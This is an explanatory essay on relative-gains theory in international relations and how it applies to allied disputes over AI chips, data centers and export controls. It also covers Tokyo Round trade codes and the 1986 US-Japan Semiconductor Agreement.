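# Relative-gains frictions among allied states over AI

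## What relative gains are, and what allies have to divide in AI

In international relations, a state's absolute gain from a deal is how much better off it is than it would be without the deal. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its partner. Realists, who argue that states have to watch one another's power because no authority stands above them, hold that governments sometimes turn down cooperation that would benefit them because their partner would benefit more. AI is a new area in which to examine this claim, because the United States and its allies and partners in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf build the technology together but dispute who gets the chips, the data centers, the revenue and access to the strongest models.

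Suppose two allied states, A and B, are considering a joint chip project that would make A $10 billion a year better off and B $16 billion. A government in A that looks only at absolute gains would sign, and would do so just as readily if B stood to gain $160 billion. A government that cares about relative gains would also weigh the $6 billion a year shift in B's favor. It might sign anyway, refuse, or ask for a project half the size, so that A gains $5 billion, B gains $8 billion and the gap is only $3 billion.

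Whether it makes sense for a state to refuse a deal because its partner would gain more depends on how heavily it weighs that gap, which the political scientist Joseph Grieco represents as a coefficient in a formula. His *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) makes the realist case against the neoliberal institutionalists, who are more hopeful about cooperation. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) describes them as assuming that states care mainly about absolute gains.

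A could also ask B for money. If B hands over 3 of its 16, both gain 13 and the gap disappears. A refusal is therefore puzzling even for someone who accepts the realist picture. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, sets out two conditions that must both hold before relative gains can block a deal. First, B must be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its larger gain to pressure A later. Tit-for-tat, the usual remedy in repeated dealings, may fail here because the deal will already have weakened A's ability to retaliate by the time B applies pressure. Second, the two states must be unable to divide the proceeds in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon complains that supporters of the relative-gains argument never explained when states would be unable to do this.

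An uneven division of gains can preserve the balance of bargaining power between two allies. If A's economy is worth 100 and B's 160, gains of 10 and 16 bring them to 110 and 176, so B is still 1.6 times A's size. Knowing that B gained more is therefore not enough to tell whether A's relative position weakened.

### Five reasons for allies to quarrel

In the strict sense, a state acts on a relative-gains motive when it refuses or shrinks a deal that would benefit it *because* its ally would gain more. A refusal alone is weak evidence of this motive. Stronger evidence would be officials naming the ally's gain as their objection, and one would expect them to keep objecting after a better offer. If the terms improve from 10 for state A and 16 for its ally to 14 and 24, A gains more but the gap widens from 6 to 10, and a government that puts enough weight on the gap will prefer the old terms.

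A government that is only bargaining over shares gladly takes the 14. Fearon defines a bargaining problem as a situation in which both sides prefer any of several agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. Such a situation would lead to offers and counteroffers, bluffs about the lowest acceptable terms, perhaps a long deadlock, and usually an agreement. A long deadlock can occur without any relative-gains motive. In Fearon's model, the more the parties value future benefits, the stronger their incentive to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for years. Allies expect to deal with each other for decades, so slow and bad-tempered talks between them are roughly what the model predicts.

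Concern about relative gains differs from concern about leakage, which occurs when chips, computing power or know-how pass through an ally to a rival (in practice China). A government worried about leakage does not object to the ally's profit. It asks the ally for inspections, checks on customers and tighter export rules in its own law. It demands the most from countries with busy trade routes to China, and it eases its demands once the ally closes the route.

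The fear has some basis. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The range is very wide, but trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

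Allies also face dependence risk, the danger that a supplier state cuts off something its ally cannot replace. Liu and Yang (2024), in *International Power*, model how trade gives some countries this kind of leverage over others. The buyer is usually the one that worries, and a larger share of the revenue does little to reassure it. It wants guaranteed supply, or it pays extra for a second source, or it builds its own version and accepts worse quality. Dependence risk is similar to the relative-gains motive, since both concern what a partner might do later, but a state can have one concern without the other. If we reverse the numbers so that A gains 16 and B gains 10, A has no relative-gains complaint, yet it may still depend on B for a part that nobody else makes.

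Domestic interests can produce a refusal that looks the same from abroad as the realist one. A's gain of 10 may combine a gain of 14 for companies that buy chips with a loss of 4 for companies that make them, and the chip makers may have influence over the minister. The evidence for this is domestic, in that the losing industry lobbies, ministries contradict each other, and the government's position changes after an election or once it compensates the losers.

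A dispute can involve more than one of these motives. Public statements are of limited help in telling them apart, because security is a more acceptable reason to give for refusing than envy of an ally or a favor to a domestic firm.

The realist claim is also hardest to defend among allies. If A and B face a common rival, part of B's 16 strengthens A's side, so A should welcome it. Gowa and Mansfield (1993) argued in *Power Politics and International Trade* that trade makes a partner stronger as well as richer, so free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. But Long (2003) noted in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that earlier studies had reached inconsistent results on whether alliances raise trade.

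A clear case of one ally refusing a good deal over another's larger gain would be strong evidence of relative-gains concerns, because a common rival gives allies a reason to value each other's gains. That reason is weaker for some countries than for others. Treaty allies, such as the NATO members, Japan and South Korea, have a mutual defense commitment with the United States. Partners such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia cooperate closely without one, and Washington has less reason to count their strength as its own.

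### Who holds what

No country makes AI alone. American chip designers and cloud companies need Asian factories and memory chips, the factories need foreign machines and materials, and the machine makers need specialized parts from several countries, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lays out.

The American share is by far the largest. Large US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design of AI chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Nvidia's products alone account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for all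 other countries, including America's allies. Epoch AI also found that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, come almost entirely from the United States and China. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable American models, 30 Chinese, 5 South Korean and 2 European. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a larger sample of 164 models, of which 79 are Chinese, 68 are American and 17 come from the rest of the world. The leading country differs between the two counts, but America's allies have few models in both.

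Taiwan, a partner with no American defense treaty, makes the chips. Stanford HAI reports that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although its American expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). By Akimitsu's figures, the company also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip.

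TSMC in turn relies on the Netherlands' ASML, the world's only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography scanners, which print the finest circuits. Japan's strength is harder to put in one number because it is spread across many machines and materials. Akimitsu finds that five firms sell 70 percent of the equipment for chip factories and five supply 90 percent of silicon wafers. Japan's Tokyo Electron is one of the big equipment makers, and its Shin-Etsu and Sumco are big wafer makers. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports from 2025 Chinese customs data that Japan and the Netherlands are also China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, so complying with any American request to stop such sales would cost their companies money.

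South Korean firms lead the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need stacked right beside the processor. Only three companies supply it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts South Korea's SK Hynix at 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung at 33 percent, and the American firm Micron at 18 percent.

Akimitsu measures market concentration in several of these steps with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing, where American companies lead, scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and extreme-ultraviolet lithography 10,000. Taiwanese and Dutch companies dominate the chipmaking steps with the highest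 scores.

Akimitsu adds that each input is a small part of the final cost, so even a steep price rise would barely change the price of the finished product, whereas losing the input would stop production. Dependence is therefore a risk for both the United States and its suppliers, even though Washington has used export controls far more freely than the suppliers have.

The Gulf states bring energy and capital. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most profitable countries for a data center, mainly because data centers can open sooner there. It estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so a company should accept at least double the American power price to open a year sooner. This makes quick access to electricity a bargaining asset in a year when the biggest American technology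 companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters, according to another Carnegie Endowment estimate.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Announced projects are not always built, and in April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

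Apart from Dutch lithography, the European Union's main assets in AI are its market of some 450 million people and its power to regulate that market. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes the EU among the places that host no frontier developer. France's Mistral AI trains general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power falls below the study's threshold for the frontier. Of the twenty jurisdictions studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, and American companies that want European customers have to take that requirement into account.

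The United States has 72 percent of the hardware at home, so it is not obvious why it should fear an ally gaining more from one data-center deal. An ally has more reason to mind that the American side so often gets the larger share. But total computing power may be the wrong measure, because an ally that learned to make what it now buys from American companies would change the relationship even if its share of the total stayed small.

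### How an American export control works

Washington decides who gets chips mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense, before it approves a license application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. For some destinations officials start from a presumption of approval, and for others from a presumption of denial. A license exception lets the seller ship without applying if the sale meets stated conditions. One country can therefore get a chip at once while another waits months for the same chip. BIS can also change a country's position by amending a rule, as it did for much of the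 world with its three-tier rule of January 2025.

Export controls that stopped at the American border would miss most of the supply chain, because the chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory that uses American machines can need an American license before it is sold to a Chinese customer, even if it never enters the United States. The rule can also cover Dutch or Japanese machines. Allied governments have reason to bargain for an exemption, because without one their companies may need Washington's permission to sell their own products.

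## The realist argument about allies and its critics, 1979 to 1993

Kenneth Waltz gave the relative-gains argument its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding book of structural realism. Waltz wrote that insecure states considering cooperation for mutual gain have to ask who will gain more. If one state gains twice as much as the other, it may use its larger share to damage or even destroy the other. A larger total gain doesn't remove this problem, because each state still has to worry about how the other will use its added strength. Waltz also thought that states fear depending on others for goods and services (dependence risk).

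Waltz already treated allies as a partial exception to the rule that states worry about relative gains. He observed that after 1945, when two superpowers overshadowed them, Britain, France, West Germany and Italy came to regard war among themselves as impossible and could then accept deals in which a neighbor gained more. They still quarreled, but about less dangerous things. Much of the later debate is about how large this exception is.

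Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) started from realist premises but reached a more hopeful conclusion about cooperation. In Keohane's account, the usual obstacle to cooperation is cheating. Two governments that agree to open their markets both gain if both comply, but each would gain more by keeping its own barriers while the other removes them, and no court can force either to comply. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Institutions make cheating less attractive by reporting who has complied, making new agreements easier to reach, and keeping the same governments dealing with each other for years, so that a state that cheats loses cooperation it would want later.

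Grieco objected that Keohane had kept the realist premise of anarchy but changed what states want under it. Keohane took anarchy to mean that nobody enforces promises, but for realists it also means that nobody rescues a state under attack, so a state has to care how strong its partners are becoming. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites Arthur Stein, another theorist of international institutions, who admitted that assuming states look only at their own returns is "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest."

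### Grieco's function

Grieco wrote the realist view as a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k, the sensitivity coefficient, is the weight the state gives to the gap between them. In the chip project, state A gains $10 billion and its ally B gains $16 billion, so the gap is $6 billion and the project is worth 10 − 6k billion dollars to A. If k is 0, A is the state that Keohane assumes, and the project is worth the full $10 billion. If k is 1, the project is worth $4 billion and A still signs, but if k is 2, it is worth −$2 billion and A refuses. A refuses whenever k is above 10/6, or about 1.67.

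Keohane's remedies do not overcome a refusal of this kind. Even if an inspector guaranteed that B would keep its word, A would still refuse, because A objects to what happens when B keeps its word.

A coefficient of 1.67 means that A treats each dollar of B's lead as a loss of $1.67 to itself, which is a strong aversion and seems a lot to assume of an ally. But the threshold falls as the deal becomes more lopsided. If B stood to gain $160 billion from the same project, a k of 0.07 would be enough for A to refuse. Allies with a low k could therefore still refuse deals, though mostly very uneven ones.

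In this formula, a small payment from B can secure A's agreement. Suppose k is 2 and B pays A $0.4 billion. A now gains $10.4 billion and B gains $15.6 billion, so the gap is $5.2 billion and the project is worth exactly zero to A. A would agree to the project for any larger payment, and B could still keep nearly all of its original $16 billion gain.

Shrinking the project does not change whether A benefits from it. At half the size, A gains 5 and B gains 8, which is worth 5 − 3k to A and still reaches zero at a k of 1.67. A does best with the whole project when k is below that threshold and with none of it when k is above. Grieco wrote that a state worried about gaps may sharply limit its commitment instead of staying out, but under the formula this makes sense only if the gap grows faster than the project.

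The formula also fits poorly with Grieco's description of states as "defensive positionalists", which mainly want to avoid falling behind, because it counts a lead over the other state as a benefit. At k = 2, a deal that gives A 16 and B 10 is worth 28 to A, while a deal that gives each of them 20 is worth only 20. A state that chose the first deal would give up 4 of its own gains to get ahead.

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) identified a further problem, a mismatch between Grieco's text and his formula. In the text, a state refuses to cooperate whenever it expects its partner to gain more, but under the formula it often cooperates anyway. If one state gets 25 units and its partner 60, a k of 0.7 gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. The result is positive, so the state cooperates even though the gap is larger than its own gain. Lieshout thought this was the opposite of what Grieco intended.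 The formula may be the better version for studying allies, because it allows a government to dislike a gap and still cooperate.

Lieshout's more damaging objection is that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state may hate that its ally gains far more from an alliance and still join, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. Suppose that A and B in the example would each lose 5 without a deal. A then accepts anything worth more than −5, and the threshold for k rises from 1.67 to 2.5.

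### What raises and lowers k

Grieco holds that k is above zero even between allies, since today's friend may be an enemy in a later war. *Partners and rivals* (Tucker 1991) lists the five conditions Grieco gives for a higher k: the partner is a long-term adversary rather than a long-term ally, the issue is security rather than economics, the state's own power has been declining, the gains convert easily into new capabilities in the same field, and those capabilities transfer easily to other fields. A common enemy lowers k because each ally then benefits from the other's strength.

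For AI, these conditions push k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, in different directions. The United States and Japan are long-term allies with a common rival, which should keep k low. But the chips that run a commercial model can also run a military one, so gains in AI are easier to turn into military power or use in other areas than gains in, say, furniture. A government that thinks its country is losing ground would be even more sensitive.

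Grieco does not say how to combine the conditions, and nobody can observe k directly. It would be circular to infer a high k from a government's refusal and then explain the refusal by the high k. To test the argument fairly, a researcher has to predict from the conditions whether k should be high or low before looking at what the government did.

The rival can also enter the calculation directly. The following extension is an illustration and not part of Grieco's model. Add a third state, C, a rival that gains nothing from the project, and let A weigh its gap with C at 0.5 while still weighing its gap with B at 2. The project is then worth

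10 − 2(16 − 10) − 0.5(0 − 10) = 10 − 12 + 5 = 3

and A signs a deal that it would have refused if B were the only other state in the world. A minds falling 6 behind its ally, but it also values moving 10 ahead of its rival.

Now suppose some of the chips leak through B to C. The value to A drops by half a dollar for every dollar C gains, and reaches zero when C has gained 6. Beyond that, A refuses again, although the gap between A and B is the same as before. An observer could easily mistake this refusal for resentment of B's profits.

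### When the weaker partner catches up

Grieco's function treats the gains as given. In advanced technology, however, the partners learn from each other, and a joint project can turn the weaker one into a competitor. Tucker's model, written for firms as well as states, looks at this from the side of the stronger partner. It begins with a ratio, x, of the weaker partner's capability to the stronger's, each scored from 1 to 5. A partner with a score of 2 working with one that scores 4 gives an x of 0.5. The stronger partner's net payoff is

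y = bx − αe^x

where b stands for the coefficient that Tucker writes as κ, to keep it apart from Grieco's k. The first term is the benefit, which rises steadily because a more capable partner has more to contribute. The second is the cost in lost position, which rises faster and faster as the partner comes closer. The coefficient α measures how much the stronger partner minds that loss, much as k does for Grieco.

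The payoff is highest where one more unit of x adds as much cost as benefit, which happens when b = αe^x, or x = ln(b/α). To illustrate the shape, we can set b to 10 and try two values of α.

| Weaker partner's capability relative to the stronger's (x) | Net payoff when α = 6 | Net payoff when α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −5.3 | −7.8 |
| 0.5 | −4.9 | −8.2 |
| 1.0 | −6.3 | −11.7 |

When α is 6, the best partner is about half as capable as the stronger state, because a much weaker partner contributes too little and an equal one is too threatening. When α is 8, the best partner is only about a fifth as capable, so a state that becomes more anxious about its position should prefer weaker partners.

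Every payoff in the table is negative because, in Tucker's formula, the curve stays below zero whenever it peaks at a partner weaker than the stronger state. Taken literally, the formula implies that in such cases the stronger state never collaborates for the technical benefits alone. This fits Tucker's "compensation principle", under which the weaker side has to accept worse terms or make a side-payment to cover the stronger side's loss of position. In the first column, an equal partner would have to pay 6.3 and a partner half as capable would have to pay 4.9.

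The model implies that the United States will treat allies differently depending on how far behind they are. An ally far behind is no threat, but it has little to offer as a co-developer, so Washington has more reason to sell it finished products than to build with it. Allies at a moderate distance make the best partners. Those close behind can expect the most resistance and the highest demands, even though they could contribute the most. Lieshout reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, arguing that states are less sensitive to gaps when one is far more powerful and more sensitive as the two become equal.

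Analysts have to work out the ratio separately for each part of the AI supply chain. Most American allies are far behind in frontier models, but the Netherlands is the stronger partner in extreme-ultraviolet lithography. By Tucker's logic, the Dutch should worry about teaching the Americans too much in that field.

Tucker tested the model on two Franco-German aircraft projects. France and Germany jointly built the Alpha Jet, a trainer and light attack plane, when the gap between their industries was moderate. In the 1980s, when the gap was small, they tried to agree on a common European fighter, but France left in 1985 to build its own. Both outcomes fit the model, but they are only two cases. France also wanted a lighter aircraft than its partners did, and the French manufacturer Dassault wanted to lead the design and believed it could manage alone. These different needs and Dassault's influence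 could have ended the project even if France had not feared German progress.

### How much the gap matters

In 1991, Duncan Snidal accepted that relative gains can block cooperation between two states but argued that the effect fades quickly as the number of states grows. If A and B are the only states, a deal that gives B more leaves A behind. If there are others, the same deal also moves A ahead of every state left out. Suppose A gains 10 and B gains 16, and A compares its gain with the average gain of all other states. If B is the only other state, that average is 16 and A is behind. Adding a third state that gains nothing lowers the average to 8, which puts A ahead. With five states, three of which gain nothing, the average is 4.

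Refusing also becomes riskier, because B can sign with another state and leave A behind both of them. A state that cares only about its relative position may therefore have to cooperate to protect it.

Grieco was not persuaded, and in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect still shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the disputed assumptions. The weight A gives each state still matters, however, because extra states help only if A cares about its position relative to them. If A gives 90 percent of the weight to B and 10 percent to a third state that gains nothing, the weighted gain of the others is 14.4 and A is still behind.

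Snidal's argument is harder to apply to AI because only a few states matter in some parts of the supply chain. A country that turns down an American offer of frontier chips has few other suppliers to choose from. Snidal allowed that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states dominate.

Powell's criticism was more fundamental because it addressed why states fear a gap in gains. In his 1991 model, two states each care only about how much they end up with. They first decide how far to open trade, and then each decides whether to attack. If the losses from fighting are small enough to make an attack worthwhile, the state that gained less from trade risks being attacked, so it avoids the trade and cooperation breaks down. If an attacker would lose more than it could win, the same two states accept uneven gains, even with no authority above them.

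A state can act as if it cares about relative gains while wanting only absolute ones. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, compares the methods of this debate to those of economists who study firms under perfect competition and under monopoly. These economists assume that a firm wants profit in both cases and explain its different behavior by the market it is in.

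On Powell's reasoning, Grieco's k can be read as the future loss a state expects for each dollar by which its partner gains more. Suppose A thinks that B's extra $6 billion creates a 20 percent chance that B will later extract $60 billion from it. The expected loss is $12 billion, more than A's gain of $10 billion, so A refuses, as it would with k at 2. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is $3 billion, k is 0.5 and A signs. Anyone who claims that k is high between two allies should be able to say what the loss would be and how it would happen.

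The United States and Japan would hardly use a lead over each other to go to war. Grieco replied in the 1993 exchange that Powell's model was constructive but left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. For example, an ally that is ahead in a technology might use its lead to impose terms in trade talks or threaten to cut off supplies. With this reply, the realist argument still applies to allies, but the concern it describes becomes very similar to dependence risk.

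### An ally's gain as a benefit

Gowa (1989), in *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, had already argued that economists and institutionalists overlooked the most important feature of a free-trade agreement under anarchy, its "security externalities", or side effects on military power. Trade frees resources that both partners can spend on arms, which helps a state if its partner is an ally and endangers it if the partner is an adversary.

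Suppose, again for illustration, that A gets a security benefit equal to a quarter of B's gain. At k = 2 the project was worth −2 to A. B's gain of 16 now adds 4, which makes the project worth 2 to A, so A signs.

The benefit lasts only as long as B remains an ally. Gowa expected markets to open more easily in a bipolar world, with two dominant powers, than in a multipolar one, because an ally whose only alternative is the other camp cannot credibly threaten to leave. If B might change sides, the same 4 could count against A. In this example, the deal stops being worthwhile once A puts the chance of B changing sides above 25 percent.

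For Washington, the chance that a partner will move to China's side is small with Japan and South Korea and larger with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have more freedom to deal with both powers.

### Which efficient deal to choose

Stephen Krasner questioned whether a fight over who gains more is a sign that cooperation is in danger. Institutionalists in Keohane's tradition ask how states escape an outcome that leaves both worse off than they could be. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner argued that states had often escaped it already and were disagreeing about which of several good outcomes to choose. These outcomes lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain more unless the other gains less.

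If states A and B can divide a total gain of 26 as 10 and 16, 13 and 13, or 16 and 10, they face the bargaining problem that Fearon later described. Better information and monitoring won't settle it, because neither state is confused or cheating. Krasner argued that power does. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the talks, act first and leave the others to adjust, or use threats and rewards on another issue to change what the others prefer.

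The cases came from communications. Krasner found that no international regime formed for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites), because power was unequal and states did not agree on basic principles. A country with satellites did not need anyone's permission to use them. Allocating the radio spectrum required cooperation, because two states that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other and neither can solve the problem alone. States created common rules for the spectrum and for telecommunications, and changed them as the balance of power changed.

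Krasner, also a realist, shares Grieco's interest in power but disagrees about its effect. Grieco argues that a state may stay out of a deal because it fears the deal will make its partner stronger. Krasner argues that the partner's existing strength decides the terms, and that the weaker state usually accepts them because it prefers a bad deal to none. His cases are therefore evidence that states haggle over shares, although a powerful state sometimes needs no agreement at all.

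### What each theory predicts for allies

Grieco and Keohane disagree about what an agreement between allies should look like. Keohane's approach favors long agreements, small groups and links between issues, since each deters cheating or makes it easier to detect. Grieco expects a government that fears falling behind to want an agreement it can leave. He also expects it to welcome more partners, because a good division of gains with one may offset a poor division with another, and to be wary of deals whose economic gains lead to military ones. Grieco is closer to Snidal on the number of partners than their argument suggests. Both think that more states can ease concerns about relative gains, but they disagree about how much.

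If Keohane is right, a chip agreement that fails for lack of trust should succeed once inspectors can verify where the chips are. Grieco's theory implies that a government worried about its ally's gains will refuse even then, but will change its mind if the ally pays it or accepts a smaller share. Such refusals should be most common when the government's country is declining and the technology has military uses.

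Powell's model predicts almost no refusals to cooperate over relative gains between states that cannot profitably use force against each other. Gowa makes a stronger prediction, that the United States will actively want its treaty allies to gain but will be more guarded with partners that could move closer to China. Snidal's argument implies that an ally will usually sign an agreement for fear that others will sign without it, except in the few markets where hardly any other states matter.

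Tucker predicts the most trouble with allies that are catching up, and he expects them to make concessions in return for admission. In Krasner's account, concessions are also common, but they go to the stronger side, whether or not the other is catching up. Weak and strong allies would both get worse terms than they wanted, but strong allies would get more of what they asked for. Tucker, by contrast, predicts that an ally that has nearly caught up would find the United States harder to deal with than before.

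## What trade and technology disputes between allies showed, 1973 to 1996

Grieco tested the realist claim on trade between the United States and the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the EU. Most EC members were American treaty allies. Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, uses archival records to trace agreements from the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of 1973 to 1979. Earlier rounds had cut tariffs, and governments had turned to other ways of keeping out foreign goods, such as burdensome product standards and government contracts closed to foreign firms. The Tokyo Round produced six codes of conduct for these non-tariff barriers.

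Grieco examined whether, from 1980 to 1987, governments followed the codes' rules, settled their disputes, and wrote the further rules that the codes called for. The ratings below come from Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of anonymous study notes on the book. The two halves of the subsidies code have separate ratings.

| Code | What it covers | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | How officials value imports before taxing them | High |
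| Import licensing | Permits that importers need | High |
| Subsidies: countervailing duties | Tariffs that offset a foreign subsidy | High |
| Technical barriers | Product standards and testing | Intermediate |
| Anti-dumping | Tariffs on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices | Intermediate |
| Government procurement | Foreign bids for public contracts | Intermediate |
| Subsidies: limits on subsidies | What governments may pay their own producers | Low |

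The United States and the EC cooperated well on customs valuation, anti-dumping and countervailing duties, but poorly on technical barriers, procurement and subsidies. Grieco argues that the EC was satisfied with its share of the gains in the first group, but expected the Americans to gain much more than it would in the second.

In procurement, for example, the United States wanted to extend the code to state-owned enterprises, of which Europe had many and America few. The EC resisted because American exporters would have gained a large group of new customers and European exporters hardly any. The EC also read its obligations under the technical barriers code as narrowly as it could, because it thought that code favored the American mix of federal and private standards bodies over Europe's more centralized system.

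Neither example clearly distinguishes fear of a larger American gain from bargaining over how to divide the gains. The EC complained that it would get nothing comparable in return on state-owned enterprises, but a government seeking a better offer would say the same. European companies that sold to those enterprises also had their own reasons to keep American bidders out.

A dispute over value-added tax (VAT) is even harder to explain as fear of the United States, because the EC was worried about a gap among its own members. The procurement code applied only to contracts above a certain value, and the EC refused to count VAT toward that value. Members had different VAT rates, so counting the tax would have opened some members' markets more than others'. For example, if the threshold were 100, a contract costing 90 before tax would be open to American bidders in a country with 20 percent VAT,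 where it would come to 108, but not in one with 10 percent VAT, where it would come to 99.

The EC blocked tighter rules on agricultural subsidies because it expected American gains to come directly out of European farmers' incomes and export earnings. It feared an absolute loss, so a government with a sensitivity coefficient of zero would also have refused.

### The explanations Grieco rejected

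Grieco also checked whether the institutionalists' conditions for cooperation could explain the pattern. The committees on subsidies and procurement met most often but were among the least effective, although institutionalists expect frequent contact to help. The procurement code had the fewest members but only mixed success. The subsidies code had as many advanced democracies as the customs code, but it failed on its main subject while the customs code worked.

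The comparison of committees is weak, because committees may meet more often because their members are quarreling. The other comparisons are better, but with only six codes, one unusual code can break a pattern. They also do little to rule out domestic politics as an explanation. Governments may simply have cooperated on routine customs procedures and resisted on farm subsidies and public contracts, where powerful groups at home stood to lose.

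Grieco's best evidence is that the EC held back on the procurement and technical barriers codes even though it was gaining from both. It reportedly received more contracts and information than it gave. But because the EC was already ahead on those measures, it must have feared what the Americans would gain from stronger rules.

Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked an agreement to close a loophole in the anti-dumping code because it would have let the United States and the EC keep their existing price systems while barring anyone else from creating one. These smaller economies preferred weak rules for everybody, which looks more like concern about relative position than most of what the EC did.

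### The Semiconductor Agreement of 1986

In the 1980s, the United States began to worry about the gains of an ally, Japan, in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a technology with obvious military uses. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers, and chipmakers now stack it to make high-bandwidth memory for AI. American companies that sold chips on the open market had all of the US DRAM market in 1975 and 5 percent in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. Their share of the market for all chips fell from 60 percent to less than half between 1975 and 1985, while the Japanese share rose from 20 to 40 percent.

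*Demanding Results* (Kunkel, 2001) reconstructs the American response from documents and interviews with the negotiators. In 1985, a slump cut the price of a common memory chip from more than $3 to 30 cents. Large Japanese electronics groups could keep investing through the losses, but American chipmakers laid off thousands of workers, and several, including Intel, stopped making DRAM. The American chip industry association complained that US firms had about 55 percent of the European chip market but only about 10 percent of the Japanese one. The American chipmaker Micron accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices.

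The officials who took up the industry's case believed national security was at stake. Michael Smith, the deputy US trade representative, recalled feeling that "the crown jewels of the United States were at stake." Smith and the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, both said they feared becoming dependent on Japan for chips. Their stated worry was therefore mainly dependence risk, although Smith also doubted that the leader of the free world could accept that position.

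Japan signed the agreement in September 1986, while its companies faced dumping cases. It promised to monitor the prices of its chip exports, including those to third countries, and to help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that the foreign share of the Japanese market would rise to slightly above 20 percent within five years. Japan "welcomed" this outcome but did not clearly promise it.

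The negotiators disagree about where the 20 percent figure came from. Yeutter remembered arguing that American companies had about 8 percent of the market in Japan and more than 40 percent elsewhere, so the fair figure had to lie somewhere between. Smith called 20 percent a Japanese idea. Makoto Kuroda, the Japanese negotiator, denied this and recalled that the Americans insisted on a number, and that 30 percent was too high but 20 was acceptable as an *expectation*. Whoever is right, this was a fairly pure case of haggling over shares, because both sides wanted a deal and argued over a percentage.

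Washington soon decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement. In March 1987, President Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, calls this the largest American retaliation of its kind since World War II and the first against Japan. The tariffs on $135 million of the imports were a response to alleged dumping in other countries, and those on the remaining $165 million were a response to slow progress on market share. In November 1987, Reagan lifted the tariffs related to dumping but kept the rest.

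The foreign share was 8.6 percent when Japan signed and still below 11 percent in 1988. Japan's trade ministry sent officials out to promote foreign chips, and Japanese manufacturers began designing them into new products. In 1991 the two governments openly included the 20 percent figure in a new agreement, and foreign companies reached it at the end of 1992.

Under the price controls, Japanese producers sold fewer chips at higher prices and made windfall profits, while American computer makers faced shortages and paid more. A government whose main aim was to stop an ally from gaining would be unlikely to choose a policy that enriched that ally's leading companies. The EC, another ally, complained to the GATT, whose panel found in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of export prices broke trade rules.

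Irwin attributes the agreement to well-organized domestic chip producers, who won over the Commerce Department and the trade representative's office. Kunkel gives more weight to officials' own beliefs but also describes a divided government. Economists in the White House and the Justice Department found the evidence of Japanese barriers unconvincing. Smith admitted that the negotiators never told agencies that would have objected about the market-share talks. If those agencies had been consulted as usual, the same American fears might have produced a milder agreement or none.

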